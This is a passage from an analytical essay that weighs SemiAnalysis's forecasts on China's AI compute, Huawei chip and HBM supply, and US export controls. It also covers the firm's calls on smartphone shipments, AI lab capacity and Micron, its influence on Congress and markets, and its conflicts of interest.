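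China can also build new datacenters quickly. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for 800 megawatts. The developer finished the first 120 megawatts within a year at a fifth of US costs. Nearly 30,000 construction workers were in the surrounding industrial zone, and the region has announced 25 gigawatts of datacenter projects. These figures make a shortage of power, labour or buildings seem unlikely.

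Outside evidence supports this. Epoch AI used satellite images to study Huawei's Horinger data center, which is also in Inner Mongolia and is one of China's largest by AI computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has up to 286 megawatts for AI but only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

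Still, the 10% figure understates what Chinese companies can use, because it counts only compute inside China. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese hyperscalers' overseas leases to double between 2026 and 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. These figures exclude hundreds of thousands of accelerators they rent from Western clouds. ByteDance trained its Seed models in the US, on an American company's cloud.

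Smuggling has narrowed the gap inside China too. SemiAnalysis estimates from its accelerator model that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. That is at least half the capacity Patel expects China to add in 2026, though the chips were smuggled in over several years. The controls are probably the main reason for China's small share, but they have limited the supply of chips inside China much more effectively than Chinese companies' overall access to them.

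### Why memory limits Huawei

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had shipped 507,000 in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Many contained processors made by TSMC, more than 2.9 million of which Huawei had obtained in violation of the controls. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's supply of these processors to run out by mid-2026.

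SMIC could replace the processors, because it would need at most 20,000 of its 45,000 advanced wafers a month to make millions of them. Huawei was also building its own fabs, and in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion on chip-making tools, the fourth most of any company in the world.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was harder to replace. China had bought 13 million stacks of it, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C accelerators at about eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 rule and its compliance deadline. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and CXMT, China's main memory maker, to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million. The firm also pointed out that in trade talks Beijing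 had asked the US to relax its limits on HBM, but had not asked for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

The forecast for 2026 was probably too low, even on the firm's own figures. The 1.3 million Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 would have needed 10.5 million stacks of HBM if each had used eight. The remaining 2.5 million stacks would be enough for about 300,000 more chips, doubling the forecast, unless other Chinese chip designers had used them. The forecast also assumed no smuggling, yet in August 2026 Patel said China still relied on a lot of HBM from Samsung.

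The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should be temporary. CXMT was already making about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month in September 2025. To make HBM, it needs extra tools that form vertical connections through the chips and bond them into stacks. It stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can buy some of the most important ones from Japan. SemiAnalysis calculated that CXMT could eventually make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half its wafers, and urged the US to put the company on its trade blacklist.

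The quality of Huawei's chips is still a problem. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested the newer Ascend 950PR and found that it comes in many versions. Only some of the processors and memory stacks meet the intended standard, so Huawei pairs weaker memory with weaker processors and sells the result as a lower-end model.

### Would tighter tool controls help?

Without EUV tools, China has to make less efficient chips, but existing controls do much less to limit how many it makes. When the US announces new limits, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. They can still buy the DUV model that TSMC used for its 7-nanometre chips.

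The MATCH Act is meant to close these gaps. It resembles a 2023 proposal by Patel and colleagues to limit advanced DUV tools and the servicing of those China already had. The Dutch government opposes the bill, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden support the Dutch position, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls work and that there is no leakage. His claim doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis, which mainly objects to legal sales.

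The bill would be costly for ASML, which makes about 20% of its sales in China. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that ASML's 2028 revenue could fall by 10%. The bill would also come late, since Chinese companies have been stockpiling tools for years. Limits on servicing and spare parts may therefore have more effect than limits on new sales.

### Could China add 50 gigawatts in 2029?

Dylan Patel expects China's output to start rising in 2027 and to grow much faster in 2028, when Chinese fabs would make many millions of accelerators. These would add 5 to 10 gigawatts that year and help bring China's total to at most 30 gigawatts. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, Dylan Patel called it "completely reasonable", though some of the chips might be foreign. If most were Chinese, he said, the 50 gigawatts would be equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips.

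That is a fivefold to tenfold increase over the previous year's domestic chips. It also fits badly with his forecast that the whole world will add 90 to 100 gigawatts in 2029, because other countries would then add only 40 to 50, down from about 60 in 2028. Fifty gigawatts is better understood as what China might add if everything goes well.

The discount for quality is also uncertain. It implies that American chips do 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Chinese ones. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) found a similar gap, with Nvidia's best system at the time doing 2.6 times as much per watt as Huawei's. For the ratio to be the same in 2029, Huawei would have to improve as fast as Nvidia, without EUV. If it improves more slowly, the 50 gigawatts will be equivalent to less than 20 gigawatts of American chips.

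Even with 50 gigawatts, China would be well behind. At the same discount, its 80 gigawatts at the end of 2029 would be worth about 32 gigawatts of American capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have roughly 35 gigawatts by the end of 2028, if they take as much of the new capacity as Patel expects. He added that this assumes nothing slows the US labs down, and he thinks politicians have already begun to slow them down.

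### Does delay favour the US?

If AI systems soon do most AI research, the country with the most compute in 2027 and 2028 could gain a lead that China would not erase by building chip factories later. If progress is slower, Patel expects China to catch up in chips. He says China subsidises its chip industry more than all other countries combined. The export controls could therefore look very successful in 2028 and much less so in 2035.

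Critics also argue that the controls help China catch up sooner. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that broad controls have pushed Chinese chip designers, fabs and toolmakers to work together when they would otherwise have bought foreign products. He prefers narrower controls aimed at military uses.

DeepSeek is an example of what Triolo describes. According to SemiAnalysis, its attempt to use Huawei's chips delayed its next model in 2025. By December 2026, it was serving a model to users on Huawei chips and had published the code (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei chips in 2027 (*DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). It is also helping Huawei design future chips, according to The Information's *How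 DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and will probably rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

In 2025 SemiAnalysis answered this kind of argument by saying that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began and would keep building one whatever the US sold. This is convincing about subsidies and fabs but less so about software, since DeepSeek's engineers would have had little reason to spend months on Huawei's chips if they could have bought enough of Nvidia's. The firm now partly accepts the point, writing in its November article that access to American chips makes China "(even slightly) less motivated" to use its own.

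Narrower controls would give China less reason to retaliate, as it did when it cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets to the US. But they would be hard to enforce, because a rule based on military use depends on knowing what a buyer does with a product. SMIC's false statements about its 28-nanometre tools suggest how easily a buyer can hide this.

### Should the US sell chips or rent them out?

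Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the best-known case for selling more chips to China. According to *YouTube Research* (2026), he argued in an April interview that China has plenty of energy and empty datacenters, so it can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and that the controls therefore shut American chipmakers out of a whole market without stopping Chinese AI. He wanted developers everywhere to build on American technology, and said it would be "a horrible outcome" if DeepSeek's models came out optimised for Huawei. Huang resigned in November 2026, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

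Huang was right about DeepSeek. His argument about energy is weaker, because connecting more chips requires having them, and each chip needs HBM. Horinger is in a region with abundant power and still has a small fraction of the computing capacity of the largest American site. Selling chips also doesn't necessarily keep customers dependent on them. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a Chinese lab could use Nvidia's chips now and move to Huawei's later.

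SemiAnalysis has taken a middle position. In 2025 it accepted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, and wanted the US to allow better ones only once China could make something comparable in large numbers. It preferred that Chinese labs rent chips abroad. In November it argued that renting brings profits to American companies and lets the US monitor the labs and cut them off almost instantly. It opposed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed to restrict such rentals, and said it preferred controls like those in the MATCH Act.

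This argument works well for inference but less well for training. If the US cuts off a company's access to the chips in Malaysia that serve its users, the service stops. But a lab that has finished training a model can copy it home and run it on other chips, even if the US later cuts off its access.

The government restricted renting a week later. Since November 19, a datacenter that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China has needed a licence for its advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most exports of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, although American companies operating there are exempt. In September, before the rule, SemiAnalysis forecast nearly 4 gigawatts of Chinese leases abroad. Whether that forecast holds now depends largely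 on how many licences the US grants.

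## Who relies on the estimates and how well they have held up

People rely on SemiAnalysis by buying its data, citing its figures, using them in their own calculations, or basing decisions on them. Buying is the easiest to establish, because the firm's known customers include AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors. But a subscription isn't evidence of how the customer used the data, and companies rarely say publicly which figures led them to a decision.

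### From an estimate to an investigation

The estimate that is easiest to trace publicly concerns DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American competitors in January 2025. Soon afterwards, SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. SemiAnalysis warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s, because the Hopper family includes weaker chips made for China.

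Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, soon repeated the number in an essay calling for stronger export controls (reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*), but cautioned that it might not be true. The Washington think tank CSIS also used it in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, noting that it rested on anonymous industry sources.

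Congress was less careful with the estimate. In April 2025 the House committee on competition with China published a report on DeepSeek that relied on SemiAnalysis for its chip count, according to Claims Journal (2025). According to the report, DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors and had ordered thousands more. The 10,000 above SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 are most likely older A100s that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought before the controls began. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP then wrote that DeepSeek was "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". SemiAnalysis had made a weaker claim. DeepSeek and High-Flyer often share computers, so DeepSeek could have had access to 50,000 chips without using all of them to develop its models. The joint announcement by the House Select Committee on China (2025) mentioned only "tens of thousands",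 which was safer.

The committee's leaders asked Nvidia for information about customers in 11 Asian countries. They also began investigating its sales across the region, according to FDD's *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025). The estimate contributed to that decision, but the committee might have acted without it, since other reports suggested that DeepSeek had restricted chips.

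SemiAnalysis claims a more direct effect on smuggling. Patel and colleagues wrote that some companies had been sending China non-functional chips with usable HBM attached. The firm disclosed the scheme privately in January 2025 and later in public. It believes this stopped the shipments, because the companies' revenue returned to normal. That is some evidence, but the companies could have stopped for other reasons.

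Dwarkesh Patel used SemiAnalysis' data to estimate the return on chip factories. He told Dylan Patel in August 2026 that he had asked an AI model to run SemiAnalysis' spreadsheet on fab equipment. The result was $3–4 billion of tools for each gigawatt of yearly output, which he raised to $6 billion to cover buildings. His estimate of a hundredfold return therefore depends on a spreadsheet that most listeners cannot see, although the return is so large that his argument would hold even if the cost doubled.

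### DeepSeek's chips

Later information does not show whether the estimate of 50,000 chips was right. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a Hopper chip made for China. Gregory Allen of CSIS explained in written testimony to Congress that this comes to about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. About 2,000 chips could do this training in two months, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 with 50,000 chips or a small fraction of that number.

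The House Select Committee on China later obtained records from Nvidia and used them, in a letter to the Commerce Department, to argue that Nvidia's support had helped DeepSeek improve R1 dramatically. Evidence of technical help doesn't establish the size of DeepSeek's chip fleet, so SemiAnalysis's estimate remains unconfirmed. SemiAnalysis was more careful than many of the people who repeated the estimate.

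### Huawei's output

SemiAnalysis and the US government disagreed by a factor of four about Huawei's output in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend accelerators that year. In September, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 and called the lower figure "significantly off the mark".

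SemiAnalysis and Kessler may have been counting different things. The firm counted finished accelerators, including those with processors made by TSMC. Kessler was talking about production capacity, and his figure would be much lower if it covered only processors made in China.

If Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, as SemiAnalysis estimates, Kessler's figure would mean a fall of at least 60% while Huawei was expanding, which makes SemiAnalysis' figure more plausible. But the 2024 estimate comes from the same research, so it isn't independent evidence. The article is also unclear about how many accelerators Huawei could have made in 2025 with enough memory. It gives a figure of 1.175 million, but SemiAnalysis also expects SMIC alone to produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Perhaps one figure counts finished accelerators and the other processors, but the article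 does not explain the difference. The 805,000 estimate is reasonable, but outsiders cannot verify it from this evidence.

An outside estimate of China's share of computing capacity is closer to the firm's. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, told Mallaby in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much capacity as China. That would give China 8–9% of the world total, which roughly fits Patel's estimate that China is getting less than 10% of new capacity. The match is rough because Schneider included Chinese companies' access to cloud computing, while Patel counted new capacity inside China.

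### Smartphones

Patel's smartphone forecast is easier to test, and it was wrong. In March 2026 he said that the world was buying about 1.1 billion phones a year, and that sales might fall to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027.

Patel reasoned that AI companies would outbid phone makers for memory. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of working memory, which used to cost Apple around $50 and cost about $150 after prices tripled. Storage had become more expensive too. Apple can absorb some of the increase or pass it on to customers who will still buy, but makers of cheap phones have thinner margins and usually lack long-term memory contracts. Patel's analysts in Asia had seen Xiaomi and Oppo halve their volumes of low-end and mid-range phones.

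The market research firm IDC was already forecasting a much smaller fall before Patel spoke, according to *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026). IDC became more pessimistic in August, when *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a record decline. IDC partly reversed that change in December.

| Forecast for 2026 | Phones shipped | Change from 2025 |
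|---|---:|---:|
| IDC, February | 1.1 billion | −12.9% |
| Patel, March | 800 million | −27% by his starting figure, −37% by IDC's |
| IDC, August | about 1.05 billion | −16.7% |
| IDC, December | 1.09 billion | −14.0% |

Patel's starting figure of 1.1 billion phones was part of the problem. IDC's December numbers, which 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) gives in units, imply that companies shipped about 1.27 billion phones in 2025. Patel's figure is closer to what IDC expected for 2026, after shipments had fallen.

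Smartphone shipments fell 22% to 255.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). But even a 22% fall for the whole year would have left about 990 million phones. Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) reports that IDC forecasts a further 12.6% decline in 2027. That would leave 953 million, at least 350 million more than Patel expected.

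Patel was right that the cheapest phones would be hit hardest. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall by two-thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, though part of that drop will come from phones whose prices rise above $200. IDC also expects memory to remain scarce until at least the second half of 2028, which is close to Patel's view that new memory fabs will add little supply before late 2027 or 2028.

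The error matters because Patel expects AI to get some of its extra memory from supply that would otherwise go into phones. If people keep buying more phones than he predicted, less memory will be available for accelerators, and growth will depend more on new fabs. The effect should be smaller than the missing 290 million phones suggest, because cheap phones contain relatively little memory.

### The labs' gigawatts

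Patel's estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity changed little between March and August 2026. In March he said that each had roughly 2 to 2.5 gigawatts and would finish the year with 5 to 6, with OpenAI slightly ahead. In August he estimated 2 gigawatts or less in January and more than 5 in December, which fits the March figures if the labs grew a little in the first quarter.

The reasons for the forecast were less consistent. In March Patel assumed that Anthropic's annual revenue would rise by $6 billion every month, or $60 billion over ten months. At the company's reported profit margin, serving the extra customers would take about $40 billion of compute a year. A gigawatt of compute rented for roughly $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need 4 more gigawatts.

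This calculation implies revenue of $15 million per megawatt. In August, Patel gave $50 million as Anthropic's best figure. At that rate, earning the same $60 billion would take only 1.2 gigawatts, but the forecast stayed at more than 5 gigawatts. It could still be right, because revenue may have grown faster than he assumed and the labs were moving more compute into research. But the August figure doesn't independently confirm the March one.

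No one can compare the forecast with a final figure until the year ends. Even then, the comparison will depend on what counts as a lab's compute. If Anthropic reported only the compute it rents, its figure would leave out the Amazon capacity that Patel counts as Anthropic's.

His longer-term forecasts moved up. In June he told Sequoia Capital that the two labs would have more than 100 gigawatts combined by 2030. If they take about half of new capacity, as he suggested in August, they would pass that level by the end of 2029.

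### Micron and the memory market

SemiAnalysis' reports on Micron have had a more immediate effect because investors trade on them. *“黑色星期五”的导火索？* (董, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several of these reports and the complaints about them.

In February 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted that Micron would supply essentially none of the HBM4, the newest kind of HBM, for the first year of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Micron's chief financial officer soon objected to "inaccurate" reports and said shipments to customers had begun. In May, another Micron executive said HBM4 shipments for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems had started in March, according to S&P Global (2026). In June, Nvidia's Jensen Huang confirmed that HBM4 from Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung had qualified. The forecast therefore looks wrong, although these statements don't include Micron's share of the orders,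 which could still be small.

Micron's share price rose from $395 on the day of the February report to more than $920, which one critic on X cited as further evidence that SemiAnalysis had been wrong. The share price is a poor test of a forecast about HBM4 orders. SemiAnalysis replied that its full report had described a delay in HBM4 as good for Micron, because ordinary memory was more profitable. If the report did say this, the rise is consistent with SemiAnalysis's view of the company, and its mistake was about the orders.

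In another report, on June 4, SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia had cut the memory beside the central processors in each Vera Rubin rack from 55 terabytes to 28. Micron's shares fell 7.7% that day and 13% the next, their worst day since April 2025. 董 blames the report for the second fall. The report probably contributed, but chip shares and all three main US stock indexes also fell that day, and Micron's shares had risen more than 735% in a year, so many investors had profits to take.

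The report has held up better than the market's interpretation of it. Nutty (2026) notes in *Why NVIDIA Halved the Middle Memory* that the trade publication The Elec and the research firm TrendForce soon reported the same cut, though neither Nvidia nor the memory makers confirmed it. Investors had apparently taken the cut to mean that demand was weakening, but TrendForce attributed it to a shortage, estimating that suppliers could deliver only about 60% of what Nvidia wanted in 2027. The memory was also not HBM, and Patel said the analysis contained nothing negative about Micron.

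The reports have helped some investors. One subscriber said they gave him the confidence to keep his Micron shares after a large rise, and that he had made 22 times his money. A critic asked whether institutional clients were getting accurate information while ordinary readers were left confused. SemiAnalysis had answered its critics by saying they hadn't read the full report and didn't have access to it. That may be true, but it partly supports the complaint, since a headline or summary can move a share price before most investors can read the full analysis.

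### Why the record is hard to check

Outsiders can mostly test only the forecasts that Patel mentions in interviews or the firm publishes in articles. Judging the firm's record fairly would also require old versions of its paid models, to show which forecasts the analysts revised and when. Clients may have these versions, but the public doesn't. It is therefore unclear whether the phone forecast is worse than most of the firm's forecasts or just more visible.

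Unnamed sources also make the estimates harder to check. Suppliers might stop talking to SemiAnalysis if it identified them, but readers often cannot tell whether a figure came from a customer's order, a factory visit or an analyst's inference. CSIS was right to raise this problem with the firm's figures on DeepSeek's chips.

Some figures look more certain than they are because they lack error ranges. SemiAnalysis gave Huawei's 2025 output to the nearest thousand, without saying whether 500,000 was also plausible. A range would let readers judge how strongly the firm disagreed with the Commerce Department. Patel is sometimes clearer in conversation, as when he called 80 gigawatts the upper bound for 2028.

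### Conflicts of interest

SemiAnalysis sells research to companies it assesses, which may want favourable reports. It also sells to investors, who can profit when a report moves a share price and may want to see it before everyone else does. The firm brokers some rentals of the chips whose prices it reports, so it may prefer a busy market. None of this shows that it has changed a figure to please anyone.

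The InferenceX benchmark also has a conflict of interest. Patel told Sequoia Capital that CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others have donated more than $50 million of hardware for it. That is about half of SemiAnalysis's reported annual revenue. The public test logs make it hard to favour a donor in the results, but the firm could more easily do so when choosing which chips, models and settings to test.

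Nvidia has benefited from the benchmark. At the company's annual developer conference in March 2026, Huang praised Patel by name and showed results in which Nvidia's chips ranked first. Patel told The Information that Huang had displayed SemiAnalysis's logo and talked about the slide for five minutes. Several days later, SemiAnalysis published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's Rubin chips, which Patel cites as evidence that flattery doesn't influence him. He also said Nvidia once briefly banned him from its events for publishing what it planned to discuss at a conference.

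The Rubin note is good evidence that Patel is willing to annoy Nvidia, although he chose the example himself. It is weaker evidence about smaller influences, such as which companies explain their plans to his analysts and which mistakes those companies help to correct. His best-known interviews aren't a strong independent check either, since he and Dwarkesh Patel have said on air that they were roommates. Dwarkesh Patel does challenge him on some points, particularly on why high profits won't make toolmakers expand faster, but he did not question the figure of 800 million phones.
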